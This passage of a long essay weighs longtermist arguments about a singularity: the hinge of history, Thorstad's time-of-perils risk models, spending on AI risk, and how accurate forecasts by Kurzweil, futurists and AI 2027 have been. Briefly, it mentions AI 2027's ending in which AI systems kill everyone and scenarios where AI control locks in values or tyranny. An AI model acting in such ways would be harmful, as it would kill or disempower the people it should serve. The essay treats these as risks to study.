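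The second gain is 36 times as large as the first, but the ratio depends heavily on the guess of 10%. The table varies that guess and keeps the chance of survival at 80%.

| Value of the future if we survive | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making the future as good as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 40 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 16 points |
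| 90% | 18 points | 8 points |

Anyone who thinks that a free, rich and peaceful world would achieve most of the value possible should still put survival first. MacAskill thinks such a world could fall far short, much as a slave-owning society might have pictured a utopia that still had slaves. But he also says we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, which makes it hard to defend any particular percentage for how much of the possible value such a world would achieve.

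Even a huge potential gain gives little reason to act if nobody knows how to achieve it. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that improving the future is about as important as securing it. He wants society to reach what he calls viatopia, rather than a particular utopia. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people can still choose among many futures after careful reflection. A singularity could close off those choices without killing anyone, if whoever controlled the AI locked in the values of the time.

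### Are we living at the hinge of history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020) doubts this in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He takes the claim to mean that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomically large number of people who will ever live. He measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, instead of investing it for later.

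Before looking at any evidence, MacAskill treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. To raise that to 1 in 10, we would need evidence about ten million times as likely to appear if we are among them as if we are not. For comparison, a medical trial result that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance is about three times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. MacAskill finds it hard to see how the informal arguments about AI could be millions of times stronger than that, though he does not assess them in detail.

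He adds that the claim is suspicious as well as improbable. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it. If we seem to live at the most important moment ever, we should suspect our reasoning, because people notice the importance of their own times more easily than that of other times. More than two thousand years ago, for example, the adviser Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals and unify China, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

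His other argument is that people have come to know more over time and should continue to, so our descendants will probably be able to use our money better than we can. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to leave the money to us, since people then knew nothing of most existential risks and thought slavery was natural.

### The choice of starting probability

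The AI researcher Buck Shlegeris called MacAskill's main argument "deeply flawed" in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to MacAskill's starting probability. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will have a vast future, so if we knew it was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction. Parfit, however, thought our time might be decisive because humanity might not survive it.

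Without that assumption, we have to average the probability over long and short futures. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one million or one trillion people will ever live. The chance of being among the top million is just over 50%, because everyone is in the top million if only a million people ever live. Dividing one million by the expected number of people, about half a trillion, would wrongly give 1 in 500,000. Mogensen applies the same reasoning to the real world. If there is a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the starting probability is at least 1 in 77,000, compared with the 1 in a million trillion that MacAskill gives for a future of a trillion trillion people.

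This is a good objection to MacAskill's most extreme figures, but it does not make the hinge claim likely. Raising the claim's probability from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 would still require evidence that is about 8,600 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

Toby Ord proposed starting from a Jeffreys prior, a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. In a simple version, after n centuries without a decisive event, the chance of one in the next century is 1/(2n + 2). Our species is about 2,000 centuries old, which gives about 1 in 4,000. Counting only the hundred or so centuries since farming began gives about 1 in 200. MacAskill objects that the answer depends too much on where the count begins, and that the rule would have made a decisive event in the distant past very likely. Both objections are fair, but MacAskill's own method has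 a similar problem, because its answer depends on how many people he assumes will live.

### How unusual the present is

MacAskill himself gives the best reply to his argument. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for the next 10,000 years, it would then produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth as fast as today's can therefore last for only a small part of a long history. New technologies, including any that could end civilisation or lock in its course, are most likely to appear during that period. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years or so around us.

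The argument needs only basic facts about growth, yet it provides more evidence than any medical trial could. This undermines MacAskill's claim that we lack strong enough evidence to move far from a tiny starting probability that this century is the most influential. He replies that the argument supports the next few thousand years in general, not our century in particular. A 10% probability spread evenly over 100 centuries gives each one only 0.1%. In a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he put the probability for this century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called these numbers made up and unstable. He added that even 0.1% might be enough to justify working on extinction and lock-in.

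Spreading the probability evenly over time makes sense only if we have no idea when the decisive technologies will arrive. Evidence that AI may soon do most research is a reason to put much more of the probability on the next few decades, and that evidence has grown since 2019. MacAskill has changed his mind about the timing. In an interview about a "century in a decade" with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and took an intelligence explosion much more seriously than before.

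The timing of a singularity affects whether longtermists should spend their money now or invest it. At 5% interest, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, and its future trustees would probably know far more than we do about how to spend it. But if somebody locks in the future in the 2040s, the trustees will have nothing left to influence.

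## How much of the case for longtermism depends on a singularity?

Longtermists usually want to reduce existential risk because so many people could live after us. But the future will be long only if the risk becomes very low at some point and stays low. The most popular reason to expect this is that superintelligent AI would protect us, so the usual case for preventing extinction depends heavily on something like a singularity. Other longtermist projects depend on it much less, and there is also a case for reducing AI risk based only on the benefits to people alive now.

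### Why high risk makes prevention less valuable

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and many longtermists give similar figures. Such estimates seem to make prevention more important, but in *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that they can do the opposite. He starts from a simple model, which he takes from Ord, with four assumptions:

- Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v.
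- Every century carries the same existential risk, r.
- Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it.
- What people do today changes only this century's risk.

Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

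Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 82%. Survivors get this century and, on average, four more, so the cut is worth 2% of five centuries, or 0.1 of a century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, where v is the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it shortens the expected future of survivors in the same proportion.

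Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high. The reduction is worth 0.05 of a century if the risk is 20%, and 0.5 of a century if it is 2%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that having children does not protect people's plans against extinction, since the children would die too. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes long-term investment less attractive, including investment in preventing extinction.

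Thorstad's result removes the astronomical value of reducing risk, but not all of its value. If ten billion people live in each century, a tenth of a century still amounts to a billion lives. With Greaves and MacAskill's figures for work on superintelligence, but with total risk staying at 20% a century, $100 would save about 0.05 lives instead of a trillion. That is twice as many as $100 spent on malaria nets would save.

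### The time of perils

The result changes completely if risk will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between learning to build world-altering technology and learning to control it. As Thorstad states the hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives this period.

If risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, survivors can expect 9,999 more centuries. The same cut from 20% to 18% is then worth 2% of 10,000 centuries, or 200 centuries, which is 2,000 times as much as before. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, the cut is worth

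fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1)V

where V is the value of a future that starts out safe. The first part can never exceed v, so any astronomical value must come from the second. The table applies the formula to a cut from 20% to 18%, with the results in centuries.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
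| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 3 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives the figure of 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his own table and formula give it for 0.01%.)

The dangerous period therefore has to be short and the later risk tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day this year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens today and might as well enjoy the time left.

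### Wisdom, wealth and space

Thorstad considers three reasons why risk might fall, and finds none of them strong enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how this would reduce risk so much, and takes unity between nations as an example. A country with 5% of the world's people that came to care about everyone would care about twenty times as many people, but risk has to fall 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%. Unity would also mean that countries no longer had to race one another to build dangerous technology, which this calculation leaves out. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that such unity is coming soon.

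Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that growing wealth could make us safe. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, this drives risk towards zero in his model. Thorstad considers it among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he points out that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people who think risk is high worry about new technology. Safety research can also create dangers; for example, a country that could push asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. Finally, the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

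Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century, so removing it would hardly change his estimate of one in six for all existential risk. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could travel to Mars along with the settlers. Colonies around distant stars would have years of warning, but Thorstad thinks it will be many millennia before they exist.

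### Could AI end the time of perils?

Thorstad left AI out of *High risk, low reward* because it raised too many questions for one paper. In an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he claimed only that the arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak. The argument from AI is that a superintelligence with the right goals could detect engineered diseases, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. In an October 2025 interview with Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he called this the most popular argument for the time of perils and said that anyone who credits AI with such powers is relying on a singularity story.

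He is right that the argument needs extraordinarily capable AI. At a risk of 0.01% a century, humanity would survive for a million years on average, and the AI would have to keep working throughout. But the argument does not need AI to improve at an accelerating rate. If AI took five centuries to make the world safe, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would still be worth 82 centuries. Doubts about how fast AI will improve therefore weaken the argument less than doubts about how capable it can become.

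AI could lower existential risk in the long run even though it is itself a main source of that risk, just as a dangerous operation can cure a patient. Ord attributes 10 percentage points of his total to AI, more than to anything else. But surviving the arrival of superintelligence is not enough, because other risks could remain. Suppose AI accounts for half of the 20% risk, and this half disappears for good once people have built AI safely. If the other 10% remains in every later century, the cut from 20% to 18% is worth only 0.2 of a century. For the cut to be worth 200 centuries, AI must also reduce all the other risks a thousandfold. An AI system with enough control to do that could also lock in a tyranny.

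People who accept both claims have to decide how long to wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines whether superintelligence should come sooner or later if the aim is to minimise total risk. Suppose its arrival carries a 10% risk, and other risks add up to 10% a century until superintelligence ends them. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile if it makes AI safer by more than that. A century's delay would add about ten points, so even making AI perfectly safe would not reduce the total risk.

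A singularity could also undermine Thorstad's result without reducing risk, by making later centuries far more valuable. He allows for some growth, calculating that the cut in risk from 20% to 18% is worth 4.5 centuries if a century's value rises with the square of the time elapsed, and 60.5 if it rises with the cube. But a reader who commented on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought that even modest assumptions made a future century worth over a billion times as much as this one. If every later century were worth a billion times as much, the cut would be worth 80 million centuries, even with risk stuck at 20%. If the same jump came after a hundred centuries, the cut would be worth only 0.12, because humanity would almost certainly die out first. Reducing risk can therefore have astronomical value if humanity soon becomes either very safe or very large. AI is the main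 reason to expect either within a few centuries.

### How sure does anyone need to be?

Another reader argued that it makes no sense to give the time of perils only a one-in-100,000 chance. Risk must have been low for most of human history, or we would not be here. If it is high now, it will either stay high or fall, and neither seems far more likely than the other. Others replied that risk would stay high for a long time if it followed a rising trend, drifted at random or swung slowly up and down. The reader conceded that he had overlooked the slow swings, but still thought that such general reasoning could not justify near-certainty against the time of perils.

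Moderate doubt that risk will fall is not enough to support Thorstad's conclusion. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20%, should value the cut at about 2.1 centuries, twenty times its value if risk never falls. With a 10% chance, the figure is about 20 centuries. Almost all of this value comes from the less likely case, in which risk falls, so a longtermist who reasons this way is relying on that case, which in practice mostly means relying on AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points to a related dependence. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk, so weakening the arguments that it is dangerous also weakens the broader case for longtermism.

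### Planning past a prediction horizon

If Vinge was right that our models will fail at the singularity, nobody can know how an action today would affect the world afterwards, or whether that world would be safe. An estimate that risk will stay at 0.01% a century for a million years is a forecast about life after the singularity. Longtermists therefore need a weaker version of Vinge's claim, that we can predict some general features of the future but few of its details.

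People can rank some futures without knowing the details. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined one war that kills 99% of humanity and another that kills everyone. He thought the second was many times worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for billions of years. People can agree with him without predicting how those descendants would live, as long as they expect those lives to be good on the whole. Karnofsky, for one, does not take that for granted. Anyone who thinks good and bad futures are equally likely and equally extreme has little reason to prefer survival for the sake of the far future.

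The other reply is to delay irreversible decisions. Suppose a society can set up a permanent world government in two ways, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, but can't yet tell which is better. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. If waiting means losing 10, it is worth 90 when it reveals the answer and only 40 when it doesn't. Keeping options open is therefore a good policy when people expect to learn something and can safely wait. A singularity makes learning more likely, because AI could help them think, but it makes waiting riskier, because a rival with better AI might make the choice for them.

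### Longtermism without a singularity

A longtermist who expects no singularity can still find ways to help future people, especially if existential risk is already low. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad notes that low risk favours investing wealth to build up institutions and resources for them. High risk makes such saving less attractive, but only modestly over a few centuries. With a 20% risk of extinction in each century, there is a 64% chance that anyone will be left to spend a fund after two centuries. At 5% interest, the fund would grow 17,000-fold in that time, or about 11,000-fold on average after allowing for the chance of extinction.

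In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that if powerful AI is far away, there is a case for leaving AI safety work to later generations. They will be richer and better informed, and may have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. Safety methods designed for today's systems may also be useless for later ones, just as methods for the rule-based programs of earlier decades would do little for today's neural networks. This argument for waiting was stronger when AI progress was slower.

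Other longtermists want to change institutions gradually. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and some places have tried citizens' assemblies that represent them. Such reforms can counteract the effects of short election cycles, though Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. Their value also depends on the level of risk. If risk is 20% a century, an institution that lowered it by a tenth in every future century would add only five ninths of a century to humanity's expected future. If risk is 0.1%, the same institution would add about 111 centuries. Without a singularity, then, the case for longtermism is strongest for people who think humanity is already fairly safe.

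### Reducing AI risk for people alive now

This arithmetic doesn't matter to someone who cares only about people alive today. For them, prevention is more valuable when the risk is high. Cutting a 20% risk of extinction to 18% saves, on average, about 160 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, while cutting a 2% risk to 1.8% saves about 16 million.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad), Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. This gives a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade,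 roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The AI estimate is the largest and, as they acknowledge, the most speculative.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that in most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. He notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about 5% of GDP a year when spread over twenty years. The 5% assumes that the spending would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, a tenth as much spending would be justified. During the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Jones, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a smaller mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

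Donors can save a life for about $4,000 by funding malaria nets, so AI safety work faces a stricter test for them than for governments. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, this work would save people now alive at about $12,000 each, which is a very good price for a government but worse than nets. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is Ord's 10% instead of 0.1%, and the same money still prevents 1% of catastrophes, the cost falls to about $120 per life. This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but it does require dangerous AI to arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today.

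Shulman and Thornley think governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue for reducing existential risk. The longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They estimate that cost-benefit analysis, applied consistently, would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. The main exceptions are projects such as refuges that would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. These would do little for most people alive today, so Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend only as much on them as present citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future.

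## How accurate have singularity forecasts been?

How urgent it is to spend money on AI risk depends on when dangerous AI will arrive, so it matters how far forecasters can be trusted. The few famous dates for the singularity itself do little to settle this. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was likely to be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Von Foerster's population curve pointed to November 2026 and was wrong. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 still has four years left. He expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s if he was wrong, and it didn't.

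Most people who score these forecasts therefore check the smaller predictions that forecasters made along the way, such as what computers would do by 2009 or how well AI would do on a test by 2025.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a few years, which he considers close enough because the book made its predictions by decade. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. In an earlier count, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* examined, he had credited himself with 102 of 108 predictions.

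Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had people other than Kurzweil judge Kurzweil's predictions. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports their ratings and those of a second group from Youtopia, a volunteering website. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong recruited 34 people, who made 3,078 ratings. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), notes that 52% of those ratings were outright "false".

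| Who scored | Predictions for | Number | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 67% |

The remaining predictions were partly correct or impossible to decide. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* lists how the judges rated each statement about 2019. They were unanimous on only five, all of which they rated false. Most of these were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and fully convincing artificial touch. The judges gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still exist, which took little foresight. The second highest went to a less obvious prediction, that people would use near-unbreakable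 encryption and still worry about privacy.

Some readers suspected that Kurzweil predicted the right technologies, but about ten years too early. One pointed out that speech recognition and translation apps became good enough only a few years before 2019, and thought his predictions about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology. If so, his score should rise over time, since most of the predictions will stay true once they become true. But he may not deserve all of the credit, because he expected most teaching and meetings to be remote by 2019, and this happened in 2020 because of a pandemic.

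### Why the scores differ so much

The programmer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil an accuracy score of 7%, using a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. Much of the gap between scores of 7% and 86% comes from the vague wording of the predictions. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marks this as correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also predicted eyeglass displays that project images into the eyes. In a passage quoted in the Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil’s Future Arriving*, he defends this prediction by saying he never claimed the displays would be common.

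Armstrong's rules, set out in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, did not allow that sort of defence. Judges had to read each prediction as a reader in 1999 would have, and could not give unclear statements the benefit of the doubt. The rules were otherwise generous. Kurzweil got two extra years, until 2011, and judges could not mark a prediction down for being obvious.

Accuracy scores also depend on how judges treat partly correct predictions. Kurzweil expected people to commonly use speech translation technology in 2009, and phone apps that translate speech appeared at the end of that year. A judge could call that a hit, a near miss or a failure.

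Scorers also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers scored this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Scored as a single prediction, it would be false. A forecaster can also make essentially the same prediction many times. For example, separate predictions about the speed of laptops, supercomputers and phones will mostly succeed or fail together.

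The two panels deserve more trust than Kurzweil's own score because their judges followed written rules and had no stake in the result. A score of 42% is still hard to interpret. Armstrong considered 30% much better than chance, since the predictions were fairly specific, but chance is a very low standard. Nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to judge the same statements, so we can't tell how much Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns added to what they already knew.

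### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

Some critics dismissed Karnofsky's "most important century" argument because, they said, people can't predict the distant future. To answer them, he asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three are famous for their novels, so choosing them avoided favoring people remembered for correct predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

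| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, without the ambiguous | Share right on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, people would read documents on their phone screens, and cars would travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and called the overall record "fine". Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned one, usually the author's average. If the ambiguous cases count as wrong, Asimov's accuracy falls to 35% and Clarke's to 40%.

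Dan Luu's review of futurists' predictions came to the opposite conclusion. *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022) summarises it as finding that futurists' record is "overall quite bad", and that this counts against longtermists' attempts at long-range prediction. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Those who explained everything with one big idea, such as exponential progress, did poorly even when the idea was sound. People who knew a single field in depth did better, but Luu chose them from memory, so he may have remembered mostly the successful ones.

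The two reviews differ less about the facts than about what counts as a good forecasting record. Assessments of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, differ in the same way. Later judges found about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95% confident, which would make that result terrible. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks that getting nearly half of such predictions right is still useful.

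He argues that even a forecaster no better than these writers would give us enough reason to take the idea of a most important century seriously. That holds for a single claim, but the idea combines several, for example that transformative AI comes this century, that it causes explosive growth and that the results last. If each had a 45% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be only about 9%. Longtermists may still think that is enough to take the idea seriously.

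### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The predictions closest to singularity forecasts are dates for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 of them, going back to the 1950s. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, made in 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

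Experts do well at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, but people forecasting the first human-level AI get neither practice nor quick feedback. Experts are also much better at predicting steady work, such as making chips smaller, than at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Many forecasters have assumed that AI needs only enough computing power, without showing that no new ideas are necessary.

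Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert predictions rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" was one option. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

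When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people working on general AI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% from futurists, 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from everyone else. These samples are tiny. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, the median date in predictions made since 2000 is 2030 for futurists, 2033 for people working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, as many forecasters now expect, the two groups that looked most biased will have been the most accurate.

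The record of public forecasts also depends on who chooses to speak. AI Impacts found that people who make public statements about AI give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. The six public predictions from before 1980 were all unusually optimistic, but early researchers as a whole may not have been. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes an early survey by the British researcher Donald Michie in which the median answer was fifty years. The survey seems to have offered no choices between twenty and fifty years, so the median is only a rough guide.

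### What the superforecasters missed

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better forecasts by recruiting people with good records, paying for accuracy and holding months of structured debate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts took part in 2022. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

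By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

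AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, surprised the forecasters most. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that the other AI questions were about how well models would do on standard tests. All of them depended on how fast language models improved, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to several separate ones. They still show that a good record on politics or economics doesn't carry over to a technology that is changing quickly. The superforecasters had also put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%,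 while the experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters' errors on the benchmarks don't prove their estimate wrong, but they remove one reason to prefer it to the experts'.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed recent forecast of an intelligence explosion. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. His reputation came from a 2021 blog post forecasting the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in *Introducing AI 2027* that the post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed.

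AI 2027 tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company. AI agents take over its coding early in 2027, speed up its research and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending the AI systems kill everyone, and in the other people slow AI development and keep control. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the breakthrough, but their median dates were later.

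One of the models behind the dates extended the trend in METR's time horizon. In its faster version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. These times form a shrinking series of the kind Ord describes, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date whatever its starting value. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this assumption, arguing that the model's creators had given little evidence for it even though it largely decided the result.

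For example, suppose the first doubling takes five months and AI needs a horizon of 20,000 hours, about ten years of work. It would reach that horizon in 39 months starting from one hour, or 47 months starting from one second. A starting horizon 3,600 times shorter would therefore delay the result by only eight months, whereas with steady doublings the delay would be nearly five years. The authors had a reason to expect some acceleration, since a system that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon. But that doesn't show that the acceleration has begun, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

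The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published a heavily revised model on 31 December 2025 and a clarification of its changing forecast dates in January 2026. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published that February, estimates that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of progress in the story took about eighteen months. The project had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but no model had reached that by the end of the year.

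Even this careful grade depends on the scoring method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports 58 to 66% when it averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over single predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction scores 84%. According to the AI Futures Project (2026), one author also thinks the grade may be too harsh. The forecasters had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, before METR's trial found that it slowed some of them down. The help available in late 2025 was about what they thought existed at the start of the year, so the grade shows almost no progress there, although there had been plenty. This is a fair point about the pace of progress, but the original estimate was still wrong.

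At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in chips and staff to slow. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Events in 2026 matched the scenario more closely. In the scenario, AI was making the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster at the start of the year. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. That finding covers capabilities as a whole, not just algorithms, but it suggests that 50% was about right or slightly low. By November the group expected an intelligence explosion to start in 2027 after all.

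Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also predicted human-level AI by 2027, has a similar record so far. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) marks three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade away. The scorecard is one person's judgement, but it states in advance what evidence would change each mark.

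### Too early and too late

Until human-level AI exists, forecasts of its arrival can fail only by being too early, so the failures that sceptics often point out are all of that kind. A 1970 forecast that it would arrive by 1990 failed 36 years ago, but we can't know whether a forecast of 2100 is too late until such AI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, every forecast of a later date will turn out to be wrong, including the 2047 median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The fifteen failed forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala found therefore show that some people were too optimistic, but they can't show that forecasters in general are.

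Forecasters of smaller steps have tended to expect too soon the products that people must build, buy and get used to, such as smart roads, display glasses and hovering cars. In the tournament, they underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests with clear answers. Better software can raise a test score within months, but a new kind of road needs money, construction and laws. SWE-bench is an exception, because it has clear answers and *AI 2027* still predicted progress on it too early.

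Forecasts change so quickly that basing plans on any one of them is risky. Someone who took the February grade of *AI 2027* as a reason to delay AI safety work would have lost that reason within nine months.

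## What separates serious analysis from popular futurism?

Judges disagreed widely about Kurzweil's record, largely because he worded so many of his predictions loosely. It's hard to learn much from loose forecasts, whoever makes them. A claim about the singularity helps people decide what to do only if they can tell what would make it false.

### Why people make claims about the future

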